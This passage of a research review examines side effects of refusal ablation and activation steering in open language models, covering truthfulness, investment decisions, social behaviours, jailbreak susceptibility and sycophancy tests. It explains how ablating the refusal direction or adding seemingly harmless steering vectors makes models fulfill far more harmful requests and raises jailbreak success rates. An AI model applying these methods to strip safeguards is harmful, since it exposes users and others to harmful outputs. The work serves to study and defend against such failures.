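where each term in brackets is the difference between the false answer and the true one. If style explained the whole shift, β₀ would be close to zero. In Qwen the average Δ was −0.113 and β₀ was −0.120, so accounting for style made no real difference. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were −0.082 and −0.083. The three features explained at most 3% of the variation between questions. This is good evidence against these particular hints, but other differences between true and false answers could still matter.

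The models then wrote their own answers, always choosing the most probable next token. A language model graded each answer without being told which version had written it. An answer counted as false only if a second, stronger model agreed that it contained a falsehood. The study had fixed its predictions and grading rules in advance. These were the results for both formats:

| Model | Prefers the true answer of two | Written answers with a falsehood |
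|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.9% → 46.3% | 18.6% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% → 42.4% | 42.2% → 47.7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 45.6% → 44.6% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.3% → 51.7% | 31.5% → 30.8% |

In Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way. If the edit had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The 12-point rise in false answers is more than three times the loss in the two-option test, so multiple-choice tests may understate how much an ablated model's answers change.

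Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the ablated version confidently named the wrong person. As in the UFO example, the ablated model supplied an answer where the original had declined to.

Greater randomness is an unlikely explanation. The models always output the most probable token, and their probabilities were spread across tokens about as widely as before. KL divergence could easily miss the change because ordinary prompts contain few such questions and because a small shift in probability can change the output when the top tokens are nearly tied.

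Several groups have found that multiple-choice scores fall, but no one appears to have repeated this write-up's other measurements, which showed a stable probe, a rise in written falsehoods and no change in Gemma. The exact rates are also uncertain because the graders agreed imperfectly with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison between the two versions should be more reliable because the same graders judged both.

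The Gemma result conflicts with other evidence. Wollschläger and colleagues found their largest drop in Gemma 2 9B, from 61.1 to 52.8. They didn't use the two-option format, so Gemma might have become worse at exploiting the options without becoming less truthful. The two groups also made their own edits, which may have had different effects. Running both tests on the same ablated copy would help resolve the conflict.

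The probe shows that the activations still contain information about truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. It is therefore safer to conclude that the edit left the information in place and changed the answers. The evidence is not enough to support the stronger claim that the model knows the truth but states a falsehood.

### A task with nothing to refuse

TruthfulQA is close enough to refusal that some change there may be unsurprising. Fafuła looked for side effects in a task unrelated to harmful requests, in which models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether stocks would go up or down. Since weekly stock movements are almost impossible to predict, a consistent difference between two models would reflect inclination, not skill.

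The experiment used 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. For each company and week, every model received the same reports from four analysts and the same transcript of a debate. It then chose "up" or "down" and gave its confidence, its reasons, the main risks and a one-sentence criticism of its own decision. Fafuła tested the original versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B and the ablated versions produced by huihui-ai. He ran each case five times per version, which gave 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all.

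No version refused any of the decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The other differences between the ablated models and their originals were:

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" predictions | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 in self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

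A rising market doesn't explain the optimism, because both versions received the same information. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Predictions for the same week depend on much the same news, so Fafuła treated the 18 weeks, not the thousands of individual decisions, as the independent observations. The 95% confidence intervals were still well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen.

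After ablation, Qwen became clearly more confident. Gemma's average confidence barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Neither model became less consistent, and in all four versions the five runs agreed in 91–95% of cases. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model will decide.

The ablated models were not better investors than the originals. The ablated Gemma did better than the original when the market rose and worse when the market fell, as a more optimistic investor would. There was little sign of general damage. Every reply followed the required format, and Qwen's scores for following instructions were the same before and after the edit. Gemma did become less specific, as the share of its answers that named a concrete price or level at which it would change its mind fell from 95% to 85%.

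Fafuła registered three predictions before the main run, and only the rise in optimism clearly held up. Another prediction was that ablated models would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less. But such decisions hardly occurred in any version, and the difference was zero in Gemma and 0.15 points in Qwen. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and at that threshold Gemma moved opposite to the prediction.

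The remaining prediction was that the ablated models would use fewer words expressing doubt. Fafuła had promised to settle the list of words before the run but did so afterwards, and so presents this result as exploratory. The choice of words affects the result, because both models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" but more concessions such as "although". When both kinds count as doubt, Gemma's total rises and Qwen's falls.

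Fafuła concludes that the edit damaged an unrelated part of how the models make decisions. Fafuła rejects the explanation that the edit only released suppressed opinions, because the original models weren't refusing and greater freedom should have made both ablated models more confident. But caution can affect an answer without causing a refusal. If the removed direction represents danger in general, a model without it might well give less weight to a company's risks, and the optimism would be a direct effect of the edit.

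The study also lacks a control edit. Fafuła compared each ablated model only with its original, so another edit of similar size might have had the same effect. Both families became more optimistic, which is suggestive, but two families would move in the same direction half the time by chance. The experiment covers only one publisher's edits, one role and one language, Polish. The results are strong evidence that these two ablated models make different decisions from their originals, but weaker evidence about ablation in general.

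### False findings from faulty files

Fafuła nearly published a different result, based on a pilot that suggested ablation removes doubt because the ablated model made fewer low-confidence decisions. But the pilot compared 4-bit copies of the two models that had been quantized with different software. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with the 16-bit files, the ablated Gemma made more low-confidence decisions. The pilot's five runs also disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5–9% in the later experiment, which made the model seem indecisive. Fafuła attributes much of that instability to the quantization and the pilot's more complex prompt.

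A second fault, in the main experiment, was that the original and ablated versions of Gemma received different prompts. The ablated version came with an older chat template, the small file that arranges the instructions and the user's message into the form a model expects. The older template wrapped the instructions in programming brackets and replaced the line breaks with code. Fafuła threw out all of the ablated Gemma's results and collected them again with the original's template.

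Neither fault would have shown up in the answers, which looked normal. Fafuła found the template problem by comparing the files and checking how many tokens each model received. For Qwen, the number matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week. Anyone who downloads an ablated model and compares it with the original could mistake the effect of a template or a quantizer for the effect of the edit. Arditi and colleagues' benchmark scores avoid the template fault because they ran those tests without chat templates, but the scores therefore describe the models in a setting that few users encounter.

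### Some side effects are improvements

Unplanned changes aren't always harmful. The Swiss court wanted its models to translate and summarize rulings without comment, and ablation reduced unrequested warnings about the content from 7.9% of outputs to 5.1%. Summaries may also have become more faithful. A grader judged that the original Llama softened or left out explicit details in 12.3% of summaries, compared with 3.7% for the ablated version. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat this measure with caution because graders often disagreed about it, but they read some examples themselves and saw the same tendency. An IT specialist at the court noticed that the ablated model was wordier, which fits Fafuła's finding of longer self-criticisms.

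Removing refusal also raised the share of harmful requests that the court's model fulfilled on a standard test, from 14.5% to 55.5%. Another ablated version of the same model, which anyone can download, fulfilled 82.5%. This is the purpose of the edit for someone who wants an uncensored model, but it is a serious side effect for a court that only needs help with its own documents.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and tested whether the model detected it. They scored the model by the share of insertions it detected minus the share of false alarms. Weakening the refusal direction while the model ran improved this score in all five models tested. The largest improvement for each model, selected from many settings, ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 points. At one fixed strength, the average improvement ranged from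 negligible to 32.9 points.

In this study's control, weakening a random direction by the same amount usually brought no improvement, so the effect seems specific to the refusal direction. Perhaps chat training teaches models to deny having noticeable inner states, and the denial depends partly on the same direction as refusing. Whatever the reason, few people would think to check an ablated model for this change.

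### Why would refusal affect anything else?

The name "refusal direction" may be too narrow. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction is already active on harmful instructions in base models, which don't refuse requests. Chat training therefore seems to link refusing to a pattern the model already had. They acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". A model could use such a pattern for much besides refusing, such as judging a conspiracy theory or a risky investment.

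Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, but they also shared a core of internal features. If ablation weakens that core, it could make a model less likely to respond that it can't answer, as in the "Twinkle, Twinkle" example. The study also found that some components of refusal survive ablation, so a model that answers every harmful request may still decline other kinds of request.

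Similar problems occur in models trained to comply. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined existing "helpful-only" models, which are meant to assist with any request. Most were sycophantic, hard to steer and inconsistent in character, and some showed broader misalignment. Additional training, including questions about the model's character, reduced these problems, so they are not a necessary result of training a model to comply. But ablation involves no such training, so the person making the edit has no comparable chance to correct other changes.

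A geometric explanation would be easier to test. The rejected forum study suggests that the refusal direction may partly overlap with the direction its probe uses to separate true statements from false ones. Removing the refusal direction would then weaken the truth direction too. If so, the overlap, which the study didn't measure, should be larger in Qwen than in Gemma, because Qwen's answers changed much more.

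## What else changes when a model is steered toward one trait?

Overlap between directions is easier to study with steering than with permanent edits, because researchers can try different vectors in turn on the same model and compare the results. Published evaluations of steering usually test whether the target trait changed and whether the model still writes fluently and answers knowledge questions. Several groups have also tested untargeted traits, and some of those changed substantially.

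### A score for side effects

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, ran the broadest comparison. They took the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and steered each one toward five goals. One goal was to remove refusals. The others were to reduce two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and two kinds of social bias. Each steered model then took tests in seven areas, drawn from 18 datasets:

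| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model fulfills harmful requests |
| Bias | Stereotyped answers, and agreement with toxic statements about groups |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, and inventing facts |
| Social behaviors | Sycophancy, posing as a person, favoring the developer's products, and encouraging the user's attachment |
| Reasoning | Multiple-choice questions from ARC and from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions |
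| Epistemic integrity | TruthfulQA, and whether the model alters a user's meaning when rewording a text |
| Normative judgment | Short moral dilemmas, and agreement with left- or right-leaning opinions |

The paper counts nine areas because it treats the two kinds of bias and the two kinds of hallucination separately.

Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods. Two, DIM and ACE, remove a component from the activations, much as refusal ablation does, but without changing the weights. CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector and differ mainly in how they find it. CAA, for example, takes the usual difference of averages, using multiple-choice questions.

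For each combination of model, method and goal, the researchers searched for the layer and strength that worked best on a separate set of prompts. They discarded any setting whose KL divergence from the original model exceeded 0.1 on harmless instructions. So every steered model in their main results had passed the kind of check shown on the pages of ablated models.

They measured side effects with a score they call entanglement, which is the root mean square of the changes on all the tests outside the target area. If b is the original model's score on a test, s is the steered model's score and there are n such tests,

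$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}(s_d - b_d)^2}$$

Suppose steering lowers a reasoning score by 1 point, lowers a score for avoiding sycophancy by 10 and raises a truthfulness score by 8. The average change is only −1, which looks harmless. The root-mean-square change is about 7.4 points, the square root of the mean of 1, 100 and 64. Squaring keeps opposite changes from canceling and gives large changes more weight.

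Because the score counts improvements and losses alike, Siu and colleagues also calculated how much of the total squared change was harmful. In the example, the two losses account for 101 of the 165 squared points, or 61%.

### Reasoning holds while social behavior shifts

The side-effect scores below are in percentage points and combine all five methods and all three models. They exclude political opinions because a shift left or right isn't clearly good or bad.

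| Tests | Steering to remove refusals | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points whatever the steering goal. In a further test of reasoning over long documents, with four models and 180 questions, no score changed by more than 6.1 points, and each model's average change was below one point. Someone who checked only reasoning would have approved nearly all of these interventions. The largest side effects were on social behaviors, where the worst single drop was 76 points, and on moral judgment, where removing refusals lowered scores by as much as 26 points.

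The combined score of 12.9 probably understates how much else changes when a method succeeds in removing refusals, because it includes all five methods, and three of them hardly affected refusals. On the prompts used to choose settings, DIM made Llama fulfill 80% of harmful requests and ACE made it fulfill 65%, but none of the three methods that add a vector got above 7%.

Other figures in the table may look larger than they should because each social behavior was tested on only about 110 prompts. If steering changed 11 of those labels at random, with either direction equally likely, the score would typically still move by about 3 points, because the gains and losses rarely balance exactly. On the 500 ARC questions, the same rate of random changes would typically move the score by only 1.4 points. Part of the gap between reasoning and social behaviors could therefore come from test size.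 Noise could account for much of the 3.7 and 4.2 in the table, but hardly for the 12.9. Steering with a control vector of matched size would help separate noise from the effect of the trait.

Siu and colleagues advise reading the social test results as trends rather than precise measurements. GPT-4o graded replies of at most 64 tokens, and in earlier work its agreement with human graders on these tests averaged a kappa of 0.71.

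Of 990 individual side effects, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were exactly zero. The harmful changes also tended to be larger, making up 84% of the total squared change. The one clear exception was the effect of removing refusals on epistemic integrity, where improvements made up 70%. This is surprising because TruthfulQA scores consistently fall when researchers ablate refusal, but this area also includes the rewording test, and the combined figure doesn't show which of the two improved.

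### The same goal can have opposite side effects

Some side effects depended on the model. Removing refusals made Llama much worse at moral questions and at rejecting toxic statements, but hardly changed Qwen's performance on either.

Steering to reduce contradictions of a supplied text made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama agree more often with right-leaning ones. Both the full *SteeringSafety* paper and its abstract on the conference website report political shifts in opposite directions from hallucination steering, but they give different sizes. The largest shifts are 28 points to the left and 25 to the right in the full paper, and 19 and 21 in the abstract.

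Side effects also depended on the steering method. PCA and CAA could both make Llama invent fewer facts, but PCA made it contradict supplied texts less often, while CAA made it do so more often. Two vectors with the same name can have different side effects, so a test of one publisher's "honesty vector" is weak evidence of how another's will behave.

Traits that sound related also don't always improve together. In another experiment, the researchers steered Llama toward better answers to moral dilemmas and raised its score by up to 21.2 points. With two of the methods, Llama became more biased and invented more facts, although it contradicted supplied texts less often.

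Even a weak intervention can have side effects. Bias steering never closed more than 20% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, yet it changed the hallucination rates of Gemma and Qwen unpredictably. In Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, removing refusals consistently affected social behaviors more than anything else.

### Harmless vectors can weaken refusals

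According to the table, steering against bias or hallucination barely affected refusals. But that test used plainly worded harmful requests, and the original models fulfilled fewer than 5% of them. A steered model may be less inclined to refuse and still turn down obvious requests. Tests that also include jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, are more likely to detect this change.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested CAA vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and a tendency to hallucinate. They used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. Depending on the vector, this rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell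 by as much as 50.

Those figures are the extremes; the average change in Qwen 14B across all vectors and strengths was 3.3 points for plain requests, and 20.6 and 15.6 points under two simple jailbreaks. Larger Qwen models generally changed more under attack than smaller ones.

Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models more willing to fulfill harmful requests, which makes intuitive sense. Other effects were counterintuitive. For example, steering toward willingness to coordinate with other AIs made models more resistant to such requests.

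A vector that lowers the attack success rate can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Li and colleagues also measured these false refusals in Qwen models. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which had made models more resistant to attacks, sharply increased them. A self-awareness vector reduced them but made the models easier to attack. The first vector would seem better than it is if only attack success were measured, as would the second if only false refusals were.

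Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. They built both of their vectors entirely from harmless data. The "compliance" vector came from harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply, and was meant to reduce over-refusal. The other came from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a common format for structured data. Both vectors did their job in all three models tested:

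| Model | Refusals of harmless requests, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

The researchers then gave the models 400 plainly worded harmful requests. Compliance steering raised the share of requests Llama 3 8B fulfilled from 2% to 38.5%. This increase outweighs any possible reduction in needless refusals, since the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering. JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, even though a preference for a data format has nothing to do with safety.

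Three automated attacks also worked better on the steered versions of Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | Harmful requests | Original | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

With 50 requests, the rise from 10% to 14% is only two more successes, so the JSON results for PAIR and TAP are weak evidence by themselves. The 400-request results are much stronger evidence. A later abstract of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

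A plausible explanation is that both vectors interfere with safety training in the first few words of a reply. Qi and colleagues had found most of the effect of safety training there, and Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors also changed the models' predictions most there. A reply in JSON normally opens with a bracket, which makes the usual "I cannot" less likely. A KL check that averages over whole replies could easily miss a change concentrated in the first few words.

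Xiong and colleagues plotted the activations for harmful requests on a two-dimensional t-SNE map and found that steering moved about 60% of them into the region of harmless requests. This is less convincing than the earlier evidence. t-SNE can distort distances, so moving into that region doesn't prove that the model now treats a request as harmless.

Over-refusal is a natural target for steering, and a developer might reasonably test such a vector on harmless questions, general benchmarks and plain harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that with every method it tested on this target, the models over-refused less, kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests, but became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests are worth including, because the vectors tested by Xiong and colleagues failed on them, but passing that test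 isn't enough. Xiong and colleagues advise treating a steering vector like a software patch and testing the model again whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain this?

Li and colleagues propose that a steering vector affects safety to the extent that it points along or against the model's refusal direction. This is measured by the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

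Imagine a model whose activations consist of just two numbers, and let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0). A harmful request produces the activations h = (1.0, 0.3), and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 0.5. Someone now steers the model toward a friendlier tone with the vector v = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of v and r is

$$v \cdot r = (-0.6)(1) + (0.8)(0) = -0.6$$

so the vector points partly against refusal. At a strength of 1.5, the activations become

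$$h + 1.5v = (1.0 - 0.9,\; 0.3 + 1.2) = (0.1,\; 1.5)$$

The second number has risen, as intended, but the first has dropped below 0.5 and the model no longer refuses. This can happen even if the data for the tone vector contains no harmful requests.

Both vectors in this example have a length of 1, so the dot product is also their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Li and colleagues calculated it for every vector and compared it with how quickly the attack success rate rose as they increased the steering strength. In five of the six models, cosine similarity accounted for 85–91% of the variation between vectors. Attacks became more successful with vectors that pointed against refusal and less successful with those that pointed along it.

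The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship. Judging by the published statistics for that model, the researchers fitted the line to only about nine vectors. The figures describe the attack with the clearest effect, so they may make the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, a strong correlation in five models from three families is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the change, so Li and colleagues removed it from each vector and tried again. In the two-number example, removing it means subtracting the part of v that lies along r:

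$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r = (0,\; 0.8)$$

Adding 1.5 times this vector gives (1.0, 1.5). The tone changes as much as before and the model still refuses.

The repair removed much less of the effect in the real models. It shrank the average change in attack success by 15–25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 14B, for instance, the average change under one attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. So the overlap causes some of the effect, but at least three-quarters of the effect remained after the repair.

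Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why removing the overlap repairs so little even though the overlap predicts so much. First, refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found, so removing the overlap with one still lets the vector act on the others. A vector that points against one of these directions may well point against the rest too, so the overlap would be a good indicator of the total effect while causing only part of it. Second, later layers could rebuild the missing component from the activations they receive.

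*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether a steering vector's overlap with safety directions can predict side effects. It cites work in which similarity between vectors was a poor predictor of the outcome of steering, and other work in which vectors still interfered with each other after being made perpendicular. The paper's own approach is to train a model that forecasts how steering one of 67 behaviors will affect the others, using only data from unsteered runs. If such forecasts prove accurate, testers could use them to decide which behaviors to examine first.

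Siu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. On a flat page, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. If models store concepts this way, moving along one direction will usually disturb others, and which ones will vary between models. That would fit the reversals between Gemma and Llama, but Siu and colleagues did not test the hypothesis in their experiments.

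### Testing both sides of a disagreement

Besides changing other traits, a vector can fail to change the one it targets. Suppose a developer wants a less sycophantic model and builds a vector that makes it disagree with users' false claims. The vector might have made the model less sycophantic, or it might only have made it say "no" more often.

Many sycophancy tests don't distinguish a model that has become less sycophantic from one that has merely become contrary. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs each of its 420 prompts with a well-reasoned reply and a flattering one, and the model has to pick. The flattering reply is always the wrong choice, so a contrary model could earn a high score.

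Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tests both sides of each topic. In one conversation the user says that the Earth is flat, and in another that it is round. A less sycophantic model should still agree that the Earth is round. On matters of taste, the user says in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. Agreeing with both is a sign of sycophancy, while agreeing with only one suggests a stable preference. The unmodified model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite claim, which suggests a preference rather than sycophancy.

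The experiment used Llama 3 8B and 50 statements on 25 topics. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, share its genuine opinion and begin with yes or no. Buchan built the steering vector by subtracting the average activations before agreement from the average before disagreement.

On the seven topics where the original model had agreed with both sides, it agreed 93% of the time, and steering cut this by 89%. The original model agreed with true factual statements 96% of the time, and steering cut this by 14%, though the loss is 20% in Buchan's breakdown by category. The steered model was less willing to agree that the Earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism.

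A test that used only false statements would have missed this loss, which appears only when the user says something true. The original model agreed with claims such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time, so its agreement had almost no room to fall. After steering, its agreement was still close to zero, so the model would seem to have kept its knowledge of the facts.

The vector affected sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement, though both started at nearly the same level, so it was still far from a general push toward "no". When Buchan tried a random vector on some of the statements, the gap was only 7 points, compared with 75 for the real vector. This suggests that the difference depends at least partly on what the vector represents.

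Buchan could also predict which topics steering would affect most, using the original model's rates of agreement with each side of a topic. The lower of the two rates correlated with the size of the effect at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Some of this correlation is built in, because if a model already rejects one side of a topic, only its agreement with the other side can fall.

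The effect depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Buchan repeated the test at half the strength with a neutral prompt that asked whether the model agreed. Agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of 3% under the casual prompt. A developer who tested the vector only in the setting used to build it would have seen much less of the damage.

This is a small study of one model, in a 4-bit copy, with one way of building the vector. Only six of the 50 statements were clear facts that the user had right, so the 14% rests on very few examples. Buchan also tried Mistral 7B, but steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison. The reason for testing both sides still applies to other models, though the exact percentages may not carry over.

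*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a related problem with steering against social stereotypes. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but aggregate scores did not show the difference.

### Why couldn't the vector tell the two kinds of agreement apart?

Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement produced different activation patterns in Llama. The two patterns were much less similar than patterns from two random halves of the same data, so someone reading the activations could in principle tell which kind of agreement was coming. But the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both patterns.

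A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations consist of three numbers, with these typical values:

| Reply | Activations |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, 1, 0) |
| Factual agreement | (1, 0, 1) |
| Disagreement | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

The last two numbers show which kind of agreement it is. If the data contain equal amounts of each kind, the average for agreement is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which no longer distinguishes them. Subtracting this from the average for disagreement, (0, 0.5, 0.5), gives the steering vector (−1, 0, 0). Adding that vector removes the same amount of "agreement" from both kinds.

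This explains why factual agreement fell, but not why it fell so much less than the other kind. Buchan compared several other properties of the activations and found no difference large enough to account for it. The distinction may lie in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and get lost when the model adds their outputs together. Or the two kinds of agreement may respond differently to steering as the model writes its reply. Steering individual heads would help test these explanations, since it should affect one kind of agreement more than the other only if the heads already distinguish them.

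Another option is conditional steering, which adds the vector only for some prompts. Siu and colleagues tested a version in which the software steers only if a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference pattern. For removing refusals, this worked as well as steering with no KL limit, and the side effects were close to those with the limit. It worked less well for bias because the prompts were too similar to ordinary ones, so the software steered when it shouldn't have. In one case, conditionally steering Llama away from contradicting a supplied text made it more willing to fulfill harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral questions.

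For some purposes, a developer may not need a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared a range of steering methods with asking for the desired behavior in the prompt. On both models tested, no steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Buchan's results include a similar comparison, although that wasn't the study's purpose. Without steering, replacing the casual prompt with the neutral one cut agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%, and the model still agreed with every true statement.

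## Does a cap on capability loss prevent side effects?

Side effects can occur even when a developer chooses the modification that works best within a stated limit on damage. Strength matters, since side effects generally grew along with the intended effect in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. But when Siu and colleagues capped KL divergence, social behaviors still shifted while reasoning scores held. Raj capped the loss of benchmark accuracy instead, and then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

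### Choosing the strongest setting within a limit

Raj steered four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) toward and away from seven traits. The traits included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. For each of the 56 combinations of model, trait and direction, the procedure was:

1. Choose the layer on behavior alone. Raj picked the layer where steering in both directions most changed the probability of the answer that shows the trait.
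2. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and measure accuracy on about 1,400 to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.
3. Among the strengths that stay within the limit on all three tests, take the one with the largest effect on the trait. Zero is always allowed, so the procedure can leave the model alone.
4. Freeze the choice and test it on new questions. If it fails, record the failure and don't choose again.

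The limit in step 3 applies to a cautious estimate of the loss. If ΔAₖ is the change in accuracy on benchmark k, and LCB₉₅ is its 95% lower confidence bound, a strength α qualifies when

$$\min_k \mathrm{LCB}_{95}[\Delta A_k(\alpha)] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Suppose MMLU accuracy falls by 0.5 points, but the data can't rule out a fall of 1.6. That strength fails the 1-point limit and passes the 3-point one.

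A setting held up if the new questions confirmed its effect on the trait and all three benchmarks again stayed within the limit:

| Limit | Nonzero settings chosen | Held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on the traits were consistent, averaging 12.5 percentage points across all the distinct settings on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data. At the 1-point limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the trait, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

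Some of those failures are probably statistical. Imagine that steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, with equal numbers of gains and losses. The true change is zero, but the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{1500}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

so the lower bound would typically lie about a point below zero. A harmless setting could fail a 1-point limit about half the time on one benchmark, and more often on three. Raj acknowledges that the result at this limit may partly reflect cautious bounds. Luck in the first round matters too, since some settings qualify only because they did unusually well on the selection questions.

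### What the limit left unprotected

Raj then ran the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on tests that had not been used to choose them. GSM8K scores fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, so each was worth 1.6 points, and the fall was statistically supported in just 14 of the 56 conditions. A test this small could easily have missed moderate losses in the other 42. The average is stronger evidence of a loss, although every condition used the same 64 questions.

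Steering may reduce mathematics performance more because it is active at every written step, and errors accumulate across steps. If it added a 2% chance of error at each of five steps, nearly a tenth of otherwise correct answers would be wrong.

Perplexity on WikiText-2 also rose by an average of 6.6%, more than twice the rise for the ordinary 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in llama.cpp's table.

The models then wrote free answers to 24 prompts for each of three traits. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the trait, without knowing which setting had produced it:

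| Trait | Steered away from it | Original | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whether Raj steered toward or away from it, even though the same settings had moved answers the intended way in seven of eight tests on two-option TruthfulQA questions. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore release an "anti-hallucination" vector that makes the model's writing less reliable. However, the rise is only about 0.2 on a small set of prompts, and Raj didn't check the grader against human ratings.

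Llama 3.1 also sometimes kept writing until it reached the 4,096-token limit. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination. Raj removed those prompts before grading, so the averages leave out some of the clearest failures.

A cap on KL divergence would not have been a good substitute, because vectors that cause the same KL divergence can have very different effects on the target traits. As a control, Raj scaled random vectors until they caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real vectors. The random vectors had almost no effect on the target traits, while the real ones had an average effect of 12.4 points.

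### Does the angle between two vectors predict side effects?

In Raj's tests, the cosine similarity between two traits' vectors only weakly predicted how steering with one would change the other trait, so a developer can't rely on comparing vectors instead of testing each behavior. Raj steered with one trait's vector and measured another trait, for all 42 ordered pairs of traits, at seven depths in each of the four models. The rank correlation between the cosine similarity and the change in the second trait was 0.29. It dropped to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, which means the similarity gave almost no information about how much the second trait would change.

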